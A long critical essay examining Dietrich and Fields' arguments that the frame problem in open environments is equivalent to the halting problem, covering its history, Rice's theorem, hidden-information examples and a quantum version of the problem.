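# Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields on the Frame Problem, the Halting Problem and Limit Paradoxes

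## The frame problem, the halting problem and the authors' first argument

Eric Dietrich is a philosopher at Binghamton University in New York, and Chris Fields is a cognitive scientist. They have written together since the early 1990s about what finite minds and machines cannot do. In *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (1995), they argued that no computer or other physical system could take account of everything relevant to a belief before adopting it. In 2015 they argued that science makes discoveries that contradict its own assumptions, and that these contradictions are true. In *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems* (2020), they offered a proof that working out what an action changes in an open environment is as hard as deciding whether a computer program ever stops. The 1995 and 2020 papers both grow out of the frame problem, a puzzle from the early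 years of artificial intelligence.

### What an action leaves alone

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe a changing world in mathematical logic, so that a machine could deduce the results of its actions. They ran into what they named the frame problem: the problem of determining what an action changes, and what it leaves unchanged, without checking everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

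- After someone paints object x with colour c, x has colour c.
- After someone moves object x to place p, x is at p.

Suppose object A is red and is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. By common sense, we conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but a logician can derive only its location from the two rules. The painting rule gives A's colour just after the painting, and the moving rule does not mention colour. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every world that fits the premises, and a world in which moving things outdoors turns them green breaks neither rule.

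The obvious remedy is to write down the missing knowledge. A frame axiom is a rule that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged. One such rule is that if x had colour c before someone moved it, x has colour c afterwards. The example needs two frame axioms, one for moving and colour and one for painting and position. With M actions and N properties there are M times N pairs, and nearly all of them need an axiom, because most actions affect very few properties. With 50 actions and 100 properties, there are 5,000 pairs. If each action changes two properties, 100 pairs are real effects and the designer has to write frame axioms for the other 4,900. Adding another action requires 98 more. A single general axiom can't replace them. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers the rule that blue things stay blue and immediately rejects it, because it is false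 in any world that contains red paint.

The designer wants to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. AI researchers call this rule of thumb, which has an open-ended list of exceptions, the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot accommodate such a rule, because adding premises to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. If the theory implies that a moved object keeps its colour, it still implies this after we add the premise that someone moved the object into a pot of paint.

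Raymond Reiter proposed a solution to the frame problem in 1980, and Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* traces its history. Reiter added a new kind of inference rule, the default. If x has a property before an action, and nothing derivable contradicts x's having it afterwards, we may conclude that x still has it. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob is not, and Bob walks in. The default lets us conclude that Alice is still in the room, though no axiom covers the effect of Bob's entrance on her.

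Researchers took about twenty years to trust the idea. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott tested a related method of McCarthy's, which prefers the descriptions of events with the fewest abnormalities. They gave it a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. The method allowed one outcome in which the gun mysteriously became unloaded and Fred survived. Researchers also came to doubt Reiter's rule, which Hanks and McDermott had not tested. Programs called answer set solvers later made it practical to compute with defaults, and by 2001 engineers had used a version of Reiter's rule in software that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre with several parts of its control system broken. Other solutions exist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the technical frame problem is more or less solved.

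### Relevance, and worlds nobody can list

A machine can reasonably assume inertia for whatever it has no reason to reconsider. Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the difficulty of finding the things it does have reason to reconsider. Dennett illustrates it with a story about robots. R1's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 had this fact in memory but didn't infer that the bomb would come out too. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. Their next model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, but it also runs out of time while still adding items to its list of things to ignore.

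Dennett thinks better knowledge would not have saved the robots, so he denies that the frame problem is only the old problem of induction (how past experience justifies expectations). Even if R1D1 had a perfect probability for every effect of its action, including 0.997 for the bomb staying on the wagon and 0.999996 for there being no live elephants in the room, it would still have to find the one number that matters in time to act on it. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher whom the 1995 paper criticized, asked how a robot's program could settle which beliefs to re-examine after an action, and called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

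Miracchi's *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* (2020) distinguishes a narrow frame problem, about concise logical description, from a generalized one, about designing a machine that uses information as competently as an intelligent agent does. Hayes and McDermott resisted the wider usage, with some reason. Solving the narrow problem does not solve the general one, and a proof that the general one has no solution would not count against the Shuttle software.

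In 2020 Dietrich and Fields treat a practical rather than logical version of the frame problem, which asks which pairs of object and property an agent needs to update after an action. They grant that enumeration solves it in a closed domain, which has finitely many objects, each with finitely many properties. A storeroom with 200 objects and 30 properties per object has 6,000 pairs, and a program that knows how its actions work can check them all, so the only issue is speed. Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, operated in surroundings so bare that such exhaustive checking worked. An open domain is an environment whose objects and properties cannot all be listed in advance, such as the sea floor, another planet or a house with people in it.

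An open domain can be finite. An attic, for example, holds a finite number of things, but a robot that has never been there has no list of them. The difference between open and infinite affects what a proof about open domains can show, because computability theorems concern infinite families of questions.

### Programs that never stop

A yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances is undecidable when no single algorithm answers correctly in every instance. A question with finitely many instances is always decidable, because an algorithm can look up the answers in a finite table, even if nobody knows which table is the right one. The standard undecidable question is the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Running a program will show that it stops if it does, but a program that is still running after a year may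 stop the next day or never.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual modern proof that the problem is undecidable. Suppose that some procedure H always decides correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. One could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p as its input and uses H to determine whether p stops when run on its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops at once. So when q is run on its own text, it runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

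Textbooks credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, as do Dietrich and Fields. Hamkins and Nenu find the credit reasonable in spirit but wrong in detail, since Turing designed his machines to run forever and never used the word "halt" in the paper. He proved the undecidability of the closely related printing problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published an argument about halting itself in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

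Some endless runs are easy to recognise. A program that returns to exactly the same state will repeat itself forever, and an observer can notice that. The difficult cases are programs that neither stop nor repeat. A machine with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input has only finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or repeat, and an observer with enough memory and time could always find out which. The theorem is about machines with unlimited memory.

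Mathematicians carry undecidability over from one problem to another with a reduction, which is a computable translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Hamkins and Nenu show how halting and printing translate into each other. They turn a printing question into a halting question by altering the program so that it stops as soon as it prints the symbol and loops forever if it would have stopped without printing it. They turn a halting question into a printing question by replacing the symbol with an unused one wherever the program would print it, and making the program print the original symbol just before it stops. Translating halting into a new problem shows that the new problem is at least as hard as halting, and translating the new problem into halting shows that it is no harder, so a proof of equivalence needs both translations.

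Two problems can look equivalent when they are not. Turing's main result in 1936 was that no algorithm decides whether a program prints infinitely many digits, which he called being "circle-free". He also showed that an algorithm for the printing problem would yield an algorithm for this one. But the two are not equivalent, because the circle-free problem is strictly harder. Even an oracle for halting (an imagined device that always answers the halting problem correctly) would not be enough to solve it. Turing's argument applies the supposed printing algorithm to programs that contain that algorithm, and an oracle cannot be built into a program in this way because it is not itself a program. So the decidability of one problem can imply the decidability of another even when the second does not reduce to the first.

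Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, generalises the halting result. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* mentions correct addition as an example. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program adds two numbers correctly. Take any program a and input i, and write a new program that first runs a on i and then adds whatever two numbers it receives. The new program adds correctly if a stops on i, and otherwise never reaches the addition. Deciding whether the new program adds correctly would therefore settle whether a stops on i, and no algorithm can do that for every program and input. It is still possible to write a program that adds, or to prove that a particular program does, because Rice's theorem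 rules out only an algorithm that works on every program.

### Fodor's central processor

In 1995 Dietrich and Fields argued against the view that people are intelligent to the extent that they come close to ideal rationality, though they used none of this machinery in detail. Their case study was the modularity thesis that Fodor published in 1983. Fodor divided the mind into modules, which handle perception, and a central processor. Each module is like a special-purpose computer with its own database, fast and cut off from most of what the person knows. The central processor forms hypotheses from the modules' output and selects which ones become beliefs.

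Fodor modelled this processor on science. It is isotropic, meaning evidence for a belief may come from anywhere in its stock of knowledge, so that "our botany constrains our astronomy". It is also Quineian, a term taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning how firmly it holds one belief depends on all its other beliefs taken together. Such a processor solves the wide frame problem whenever it revises its beliefs. Fodor thought that psychologists would not learn how it does this until science was nearly finished. Dietrich and Fields concluded that no such processor exists.

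Dietrich and Fields begin their case against isotropy by observing that people can rarely tell in advance what is relevant to a hypothesis. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's genetics, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory, and nobody would have expected the layout of the solar system to bear on the structure of the atom. To be sure of missing nothing relevant, a computer would therefore have to examine every fact in the universe for each hypothesis. The alternative is to prune, which means leaving out some facts according to a heuristic, a rule that usually works but is not guaranteed to. Any pruning may remove something relevant, so Dietrich and Fields hold that a system that prunes is a module. Since Fodor's central processor is by definition not a module, it cannot be a computer.

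The last step is the doubtful one. A module in Fodor's sense can never use some of the information held elsewhere in the mind. A search that could reach any belief, but checks only some of them on a given occasion, isn't restricted in that way. Fodor himself asked only for "a nonarbitrary sample of the available and relevant evidence", not all of it. Dietrich and Fields can fairly ask what makes the sample nonarbitrary if relevance becomes clear only afterwards. But their examples come from great discoveries, which are usually surprising. Someone fetching a cup from a cupboard has fetched cups before, and that experience is some guide to what will matter. The argument counts against a processor guaranteed to overlook nothing, but it does not show that every processor without that guarantee is a module.

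Dietrich and Fields needed a different argument against the Quineian property, because here the processor has to consult only its own beliefs. They deny that these beliefs are all stored. People believe that it is dark inside their livers and that there are no horses on the moon, though hardly anyone has had either thought before being asked. If the mind generates beliefs on demand, it cannot know which ones a new belief upsets until it has generated them, and checking them all would take more than a lifetime. Any real system therefore updates only a fraction of its beliefs and may miss others that need updating.

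Dietrich and Fields then extended the conclusion from computers to everything physical. Fields had argued in 1989 that the quantum theory of measurement implies that a computation can fully describe any measurable behaviour of any system. If so, a processor that no computer could imitate would not be physical. This argument applies only if no computer could do what Fodor's processor does. If known machines are only too slow for the task, a computer could still reproduce the processor's behaviour at a slower pace.

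Dietrich and Fields proposed a "promiscuous" search in place of ideal rationality. The mind compares a new hypothesis with its other beliefs almost indiscriminately, including ones that seem unrelated. Purely random comparison would rarely find anything useful, so slight similarities, for instance in spelling or sentence structure, guide the search. The same method helps keep beliefs consistent. When a new belief arrives, the mind generates others that faintly resemble it and revises those that need it. The mind also uses obvious guides to relevance. Dietrich and Fields expected such a mind to confirm novel hypotheses "some interesting percentage of the time" and to keep its beliefs in tolerable order, and an ordinary computer could run it. They called the proposal inchoate and reported no program or experiment. They held that a search strategy is rational if it keeps the organism alive long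 enough to reproduce, and that a theory of human intelligence should treat it as continuous with that of cockroaches.

The 1995 paper also contains the starting point for the later theorem. Dietrich and Fields wrote that Fodor's central processor would have to solve problems that are "either undecidable or intractable". An undecidable problem has no algorithm that solves it, whereas an intractable one has an algorithm that takes impossibly long. Their reasons concern time and don't establish undecidability, because a search through a finite stock of beliefs eventually ends. They also didn't prove intractability in the technical sense, which would require defining the problem exactly and showing that the number of steps must grow explosively with its size. In 2020, they described their earlier result as one about time complexity and left open whether the open-domain problem can be solved at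 all.

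## The 2020 proof of equivalence, step by step

In their paper on Fodor, Dietrich and Fields argued that no physical system has time to consider everything relevant. Their 2020 paper makes the stronger claim that no finite agent could solve the frame problem in an open domain, however long it had. They describe an agent that cannot see its whole environment, restate the frame problem as one of prediction, and then try to show that this problem and the halting problem are equally hard.

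### The agent and its environment

Dietrich and Fields consider an agent A acting in an environment E. A has a finite state space, and a finite string of bits can describe each of its states, so its memory and computing power are limited. E is open and has a larger state space than A, which they write as dim(E) > dim(A).

They use this to derive the "No Full Access" lemma, that a finite observer can access only a finite part of a large open environment, never the whole. The proof is that A can use only some of its state space as memory, so it can represent fewer than dim(A) components of E, and E has more than that. As a corollary, A cannot determine how large E is.

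Simple counting supports the lemma up to a point. A memory of 10 bits has 1,024 states, while a row of 11 lamps has 2,048 patterns of on and off. At least two patterns must therefore leave the memory in the same state, so the agent cannot remember every pattern distinctly. This limits what A can hold in memory at one time, but it doesn't limit what A can observe. For example, the control unit of a Turing machine has finitely many states, yet it can visit every cell of an unlimited tape. Dietrich and Fields then divide E into a part that A observes and a part that A cannot access at all. The lemma supports only the weaker claim that A always lacks some information about E, though most of their argument depends only on that claim.

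A has a module for perception, a module for action and a problem solver. The problem solver uses two models, one of E and one of A itself. A builds the model of E from its observations and fills in the unobserved part by inference. It can test these inferences only through their predicted effects on the part it observes, and E may contain things A has never thought of. Dietrich and Fields also give A a complete copy of its own program. They call this assumption "enormously generous", because no system can learn its own algorithm by observation.

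### Predicting one's own next state

In the restated frame problem, A must predict at each moment what its own state will be a short time later, using its current input, its model of E and its knowledge of its own program. A's next state depends on its next input, which comes from the observed part of E, and events there depend on the unobserved part. To predict its own state reliably, A therefore needs a complete theory of the unobserved part, including how it affects the observed part.

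There is a good case for this restatement. The usual problem is to decide which pairs of object and property need updating, but in an open domain nobody has a list of the pairs. The restatement needs no list, and it applies equally to agents that reason in logic, agents that calculate probabilities and neural networks. It also reflects the fact that side effects matter because they eventually reach the agent. Dennett's robot R1, for example, could not have predicted its own next few minutes without predicting the explosion. If A reasons in logic, its theory of E is a set of axioms, so the original difficulty of specifying enough axioms is a special case of the restated problem.

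Still, a robot can solve either problem without solving the other. Suppose a robot flips a wall switch without knowing that the switch cuts the power to a freezer in the basement. Its next camera image is exactly what it expected, so it has predicted its next state correctly but failed to update its beliefs about the freezer. Predicting several days ahead would expose the mistake, but the theorem concerns only the next state. Conversely, a robot that moves a cup can know that the cup's colour stays the same without foreseeing that a cloud is about to darken the kitchen. The cloud will change the robot's next state, but it is not an effect of moving the cup.

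### Theorem 1

In Theorem 1, Dietrich and Fields state that the frame problem and the halting problem are equally hard. They assume each problem in turn is undecidable and infer that the other is too. Both arguments concern an oracle that, given an algorithm *a* and an input *i*, outputs 1 if *a* halts on *i* and 0 otherwise.

The first argument goes from the frame problem to the halting problem:

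1. Let *a* be the algorithm that generates each next state of A and E together, and let *i* be their joint state now. A knows its own program, which is one component of *a*, and it knows the observed part of *i*.
2. Assume that the frame problem is undecidable, so that A cannot deduce the next state of E.
3. Then A cannot deduce *a* or *i*.
4. So A cannot build an oracle that decides whether *a* halts on *i*, and could not recognise such an oracle if one existed.
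5. A could be any finite agent, so no finite agent can decide the halting problem.

The fourth step does not follow, because a halting oracle receives *a* and *i* as input and does not have to discover them. The same steps would also lead to a false conclusion if "*a* halts on *i*" were replaced with "*i* contains an even number of 1s". A still wouldn't know *i*, so the steps would imply that A could not build a device that decides whether a string has this property, but a very simple machine can do that by reading the string once.

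Dietrich and Fields conclude that the halting problem is "undecidable by A", where A is a single finite agent. Undecidable usually means that no algorithm can solve the problem, but a finite agent may fail at a problem that an algorithm can solve. For example, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display cannot multiply two twenty-digit numbers exactly, even though there is an algorithm for doing so.

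The second argument, from halting to the frame problem, matters more because Turing had already proved its premise, that no halting oracle exists. Dietrich and Fields argue from this that A cannot deduce that its own next state is not a halting state, even if it has the whole of *i*. A therefore cannot deduce its next state, let alone the next state of everything else, so the frame problem is undecidable.

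But computing the next state of a fully known machine is easy. A Turing machine's configuration consists of its tape contents, head position and internal state, and a finite table of rules determines the next configuration. The configuration shows whether the machine has halted, so running the machine for one step is enough to find out whether it halts in that step. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a machine will ever halt. As *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) puts it, "no amount of waiting can confirm non-halting".

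Perhaps Dietrich and Fields mean that A has *i* but not *a*, so it knows the present state of everything but not the laws by which E changes. In that case A cannot deduce what comes next, but this is because it lacks information, not because of the halting problem.

Neither argument gives a reduction, since neither translates instances of one problem into instances of the other. We learn little from the bare statement that if one problem is undecidable then so is the other, because it holds for any two undecidable problems, including the halting problem and Turing's circle-free problem, even though the circle-free problem is strictly harder.

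### The argument from Rice's theorem

Dietrich and Fields also argue from Rice's theorem. Let S be the set of programs that, given an action on E, compute every object-property pair that needs updating. They identify the frame problem with deciding whether a given program belongs to S, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide that for every program.

A robot running a program from S has solved the frame problem, whether or not anyone can tell. The undecidable problem belongs to an engineer, rather than the robot, who wants a test that sorts all possible programs into those that belong to S and those that don't. Engineers already write programs that add without having such a test for addition.

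Rice's theorem also cannot show that S is empty. If S has members, programs that solve the frame problem exist. If S is empty, the theorem does not apply, and deciding membership is trivial because the answer is always no. Dietrich and Fields begin the argument by "supposing that a set of programs solving the FP exists", so they concede what they need to refute.

Other writers have made the same point about similar arguments. One paper used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, replies that Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no algorithm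 can check an arbitrary AI system for a desired property, but describes how to construct infinitely many systems that provably have it, by combining components and operations that preserve it.

The definition of S also assumes that there is a definite set of pairs to compute. *Naturalizing relevance realization* denies this for organisms in a large world, arguing that nobody can state in advance, as a mathematical set, which features may turn out to be relevant. This is another reason for pessimism about algorithms, but it does not help the 2020 proof, because a theorem about computability applies only to a problem with a definite set of correct answers.

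### The shorter version of 2023

Fields and Glazebrook (2023), in *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem*, restate the classical result before turning to quantum theory. They call the step from the halting problem to the frame problem the interesting direction. Their one-sentence argument is that if no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts on an arbitrary input, then none can decide whether an arbitrary agent's solution to the frame problem halts, given an arbitrary action.

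Unlike the earlier argument, this one is easy to turn into a reduction. Given any program p and input i, we can design an agent whose solver first runs p on i and then reports that nothing needs updating. The solver halts exactly when p halts on i, so no algorithm can decide for every agent and action whether the agent's solver will halt.

But whether a solver finishes is a different question from the one it has to answer. The same construction works for agents that add numbers. If such an agent has to run p on i first, nobody can always tell whether it will reach the addition. Also, anything that solved the frame problem would have to deliver its answer in finite time, so it would certainly halt.

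A time limit removes the undecidability. If a solver must stop after a million steps and report whatever it has, it always halts. Melo and colleagues note that language models already work this way, because the software stops them after a fixed number of steps even if they have not produced an end marker. They add that running such a model in an unbounded loop can make halting undecidable again.

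A solver that must stop at a time limit may give a wrong answer. Dennett's R1D1 was still proving irrelevant theorems when the bomb went off, and a rule that made it stop a second earlier would have helped little. The 2023 argument does not address whether some solver could always be right within its time limit, which is a question about the frame problem itself.

Neither version appears to have drawn published criticism. The 2020 paper had only eight citations by February 2024, according to Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), so the lack of criticism is weak evidence that the proof is sound. Fields has continued to rely on the proof. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) cite the undecidability of the frame problem as already demonstrated.

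### Two lamps

Although the published arguments fail, one version of the frame problem is equivalent to the halting problem. Suppose that pressing a button starts a program on some input, in a computer with unlimited memory, and that a lamp lights if and only if the program halts. An agent about to press the button wants to know whether the lamp will ever change. This problem and the halting problem reduce to each other, because loading a program and its input into the computer turns any halting question into a question about the lamp, and reading off the computer's contents does the reverse.

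Knowing the entire program and watching every step doesn't help the agent. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses nearly the same device in a proof about learning agents. There, the environment displays the successive configurations of a Turing machine, and the agent acts only once it sees a halting configuration. Whether such an agent will ever act is undecidable, even though it sees every configuration.

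The lamp question becomes decidable with a deadline, because running the program for a million steps shows whether the lamp lights within that many steps. Finite memory also makes the question decidable in principle. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, points out that algorithms can settle questions about which states a finite automaton will reach. Dietrich and Fields require only that E be open and larger than A, which does not guarantee that anything in E has unlimited memory.

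If the lamp instead flashes each time the program prints a digit, deciding whether it will flash infinitely often is harder than the halting problem. This is Turing's circle-free problem, which even a halting oracle could not solve. So even a frame problem that covers the unlimited future is equivalent to the halting problem only for some questions about that future.

A second lamp has no computer attached. Pressing the button lights it if a switch inside a locked cabinet is closed, and does nothing if the switch is open. The agent knows the wiring and can see everything except the switch. Its observations are the same in both cases, so any method that works from them gives the same prediction in both, and is wrong in one. Extra computing power or a halting oracle wouldn't help, because the agent has no hard computation to do; if it knew the switch's position, it could look up the answer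 in a table with two rows.

| What would settle the question? | Lamp run by a program | Lamp with a hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| Observing everything | No | Yes |
| A halting oracle | Yes | No |
| Setting a deadline | Yes | No |

The hidden switch example also works in a closed domain. The agent can list every object and all of its properties without knowing the value of one of those properties. Dietrich and Fields hold that enumeration solves the frame problem in a closed domain, but that is true only if the agent can also observe what it enumerates. Fields and Glazebrook later came closer to this view by writing that the frame problem arises in all environments, not only large or open ones, though they argued from the physics of measurement.

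The 2020 paper thus joins two separate limits, uncomputability and missing information, both of which are real. The No Full Access lemma and the first half of Theorem 1 are about missing information, while the second half and the argument from Rice's theorem invoke uncomputability. For missing information, Fields and colleagues cite Edward Moore's proof from the 1950s that no finite series of measurements of a black box's inputs and outputs can determine what function the box computes. For example, a box that has lit a lamp on each of the last thousand button presses may be built to fail on the next.

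Some limits on prediction remain even for a computer of unlimited power. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that devices inside a universe cannot always predict its future correctly, even if the universe is classical and free of chaos. The proof does not depend on the particular laws of physics. A related theorem in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* holds even for a computer "powerful enough to solve the Halting Problem". These theorems resemble what Dietrich and Fields want to show about an agent predicting its own surroundings. They also count against the claim of equivalence, because a problem that remains unsolvable with a halting oracle is harder than the halting problem.

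### The best reply

Dietrich and Fields could reply by giving up strict equivalence and keeping their conclusion about finite agents. Real environments contain both kinds of lamp. A household robot that sends a message may start a program on somebody's phone without having seen either the program or the phone. The robot can't find out how large its environment is, so it can't rule out further switches or show that every process around it has a memory small enough to check. Melo and colleagues point out that even when the memory is finite, checking all the possible states of one computer takes a much larger computer.

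Deadlines would not help such an agent either. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers programs that answer yes or no within a fixed time, with silence counting as no. Suppose that one program could predict all their answers within the same time limit. Then someone could write a contrarian program that takes the number of any program on the list, uses the predictor to find out how that program answers when given its own number, and gives the opposite answer. The contrarian would also meet the time limit, so it would be on the list, and given its own number it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. A general predictor can exist, but it must sometimes take longer than the program it predicts. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, call this a "no-shortcut" approach. An agent surrounded by other agents as fast as itself therefore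 has no general way to predict in time what they will do.

This reply successfully defends the claim that no finite agent has a method guaranteed to work in every open environment, but the hidden switch example already establishes that claim without the halting problem. The reply does not restore Theorem 1, because an agent with a halting oracle could answer the question about the first lamp but would know no more about the second. The two obstacles also call for different responses. An agent that lacks information can sometimes get it by opening the cabinet, but one that already sees the whole program can only set a deadline or look for a proof about that particular program.

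## What follows for AI systems, people and quantum computers

Dietrich and Fields conclude from their 2020 proof that every solution to the frame problem in an open domain is heuristic and may therefore fail unpredictably. They apply this to people as well as machines. For example, they attribute climate change, antibiotic resistance and the Covid-19 pandemic to human failures to anticipate side effects.

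Although the proof has gaps, the hidden switch is enough to show that no finite agent has a method guaranteed to work in every open environment. The examples of global warming and antibiotic resistance are weaker support, because people knew of both side effects long before they did much about them. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm from extra carbon dioxide, and Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. The conclusion also leaves open how often heuristics fail, since a method that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in a billion are both heuristic.

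### Neural networks, suitcases and names

Dietrich and Fields apply their result to any architecture, because it assumes only that the agent is finite and does not observe its whole environment.

The argument from missing information carries over to neural networks, since a network with no information about the hidden switch must respond the same way whether the switch is open or closed. Training helps if most such switches are closed, because the network can learn to respond as if the hidden switch is closed, a heuristic that will usually be right.

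Dietrich and Fields extend the result to recognising a system as the same one over time. Suppose a traveller has a complete description of her suitcase that fits no other suitcase when she checks it in. She also has an oracle that tells her whether any suitcase fits the description. After the flight she finds one that does. She still can't be certain that it is hers, because someone may have scratched her suitcase and altered another to match the description. To rule this out, she would have to know what every action since check-in had changed, which is the frame problem.

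This is a sound point about missing information. A camera trained on the suitcase throughout the journey would settle the question, and no amount of computing could replace it. Dietrich and Fields also conclude that nobody can decide whether two implementations run the same algorithm. Uncomputability does play a part here, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can always decide whether two programs give the same outputs, even if it can read both.

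The symbol grounding problem asks what connects a symbol, such as a word, to the thing it refers to. Dietrich and Fields reason that fixing what a symbol refers to requires identifying an object, so if identification is undecidable, reference is too. But a word can have a definite reference that nobody can check. If the traveller picks up a duplicate and calls it "my suitcase", she is mistaken because the phrase refers to her own. Their argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that a robot sent to fetch her suitcase has no guaranteed way of bringing the right one.

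### The quantum frame problem

Entanglement is a quantum relation in which two systems have a joint state that cannot be split into a separate state for each. Two qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, are separable in the state |0⟩|0⟩, meaning that each has a state of its own. They are entangled in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, where measuring either one gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the two results always agree. Physicists measure the strength of entanglement by the entanglement entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. For these two states, the p's are the probabilities of 0 and 1 for one qubit, so the entropy is 0 for the separable pair and 1 bit for the entangled pair.

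The quantum frame problem is to determine whether an agent's action changes the entanglement entropy of its environment. Fields and Glazebrook define this entropy as the largest value over all ways of dividing the environment into two parts. They use entanglement because two things are relevant to each other if they are statistically connected, and entanglement is the extreme case of such a connection. They argue that if an action changes the entanglement, a model of local causes and effects cannot predict all of the action's side effects.

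Dietrich and Fields argued in 2020 that no finite quantum computer can solve this problem. Their argument starts by requiring that the agent be separable from its environment. They cite an earlier theorem that such an agent receives only a finite string of bits through its interaction with the environment. The same interaction is compatible with many different internal structures of the environment, so the agent cannot tell from the bits how the environment's parts are entangled. Without knowing the entanglement, the agent cannot predict how it will change. A halting oracle would not help, because the agent lacks information.

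Fields and Glazebrook gave a different proof in 2023. It uses the notion of a quantum reference frame, which is a physical standard such as a ruler, together with the part of the interaction that it measures. Two frames commute if the order in which an agent uses them makes no difference. In outline:

1. A single frame cannot measure the environment's entanglement entropy, and a set of commuting frames counts as a single frame.
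2. The agent therefore needs separable components whose frames do not commute.
3. Each component has only its own frame, so none can measure the entropy alone.
4. A further component that collected the results would face the same restriction.
5. So no finite agent can measure the entropy or tell whether an action has changed it.

The proof relies on a lemma that separable components always have non-commuting frames. Fields and Glazebrook argue that components with commuting frames would carry out a single joint process and therefore be entangled. This does not follow in ordinary quantum mechanics. Two technicians who measure different particles in different rooms make commuting measurements, and we can describe their work as one joint process, but that doesn't entangle them.

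As a corollary, Fields and Glazebrook argue that no finite system can establish that all the effects of its action, including side effects, stay within one part of its environment. A robot in a sealed laboratory, for example, could never be sure that its actions had no effect outside. They reason that the robot would first have to establish that the laboratory and the outside world are not entangled.

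Entanglement is the wrong test of whether one part of a system can affect another. Nothing an experimenter does to one particle of an entangled pair changes the statistics of measurements on the other, so two parts can be entangled without effects passing between them. Parts that are not entangled may still affect each other through a wire. The corollary is still right about the robot, for the simpler reason that the robot cannot rule out a wire it has no way of detecting.

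### Experiments that do measure entanglement

Physicists have measured entanglement many times. In a Bell experiment, a source sends one particle of an entangled pair to each of two observers, who independently choose which measurement to make. If each particle merely carried instructions from the source, a certain combination of four correlations could not exceed 2. Quantum theory allows values up to 2√2 (about 2.83), and experimenters have repeatedly found values above 2.

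Fields and Glazebrook accept these results but hold that they depend on assumptions about the wider setting. Neither observer can detect the entanglement alone, so the two must compare their results. They need a shared convention, such as which direction counts as up, even to exchange a string of bits, and the disputed lemma implies that physically sharing a reference frame would entangle them. Physicists therefore have to assume that the observers use the same convention for communicating while remaining free to choose their measurements. Fields and Glazebrook compare this to the "nothing else changes" assumptions behind every heuristic solution to the frame problem.

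The comparison is fair, but it applies to all measurement. A cook who reads an oven thermometer, for example, assumes that nobody has tampered with it. If the argument works, it shows that nobody can measure entanglement without assumptions, which is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody can measure it at all.

### Is the quantum problem harder than halting?

Dietrich and Fields also conjecture that the quantum frame problem is strictly harder than the halting problem. They base this on the theorem MIP* = RE, which Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues announced in 2020. The theorem concerns interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions two provers who have unlimited power but cannot talk to each other. MIP* is the class of problems for which provers who share entanglement can convince the verifier of any true "yes" answer, while no provers can make it accept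 a false one with high probability. RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can eventually confirm, and it includes the halting problem.

Ji and colleagues proved that MIP* = RE, which means that entangled provers can convince a verifier that a program halts, even if the verifier could never run it for long enough to find out. If the program runs forever, the provers will probably fail to convince the verifier that it halts. But they may also fail when the program does halt, if they use a poor strategy, so the verifier can't conclude from their failure that the program runs forever. Dietrich and Fields therefore go too far when they infer that the verifier and provers can decide the halting problem with high probability.

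The conjecture depends on the claim that the verifier must identify the provers and establish that they share an entangled state. The authors suggest that if a procedure for settling halting questions presupposes a solution to the quantum frame problem, then the quantum frame problem must be harder than the halting problem and probably lies outside RE.

The verifier only sends questions and checks answers. It does not need to know that the provers are entangled, because the limit on false proofs holds whatever state they share. Provers without entanglement will fail to convince it of some true answers. The verifier must still assume that the provers cannot communicate during the questioning. Experimenters can support this assumption by placing the provers far apart and requiring answers before light could travel between them.

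Even if the verifier did need to know about the entanglement, the conjecture would not follow, because a prerequisite for a task need not be harder than the task. Simulating a galaxy on a supercomputer requires the computer to be plugged in, but checking the plug is easy. RE is also a class of problems whose instances have finite descriptions. Given a complete description of a finite quantum system and an action, a computer can calculate the entanglement before and after the action to any desired accuracy. Without that description, the agent lacks information, and whether a problem is in RE doesn't measure how much information is missing.

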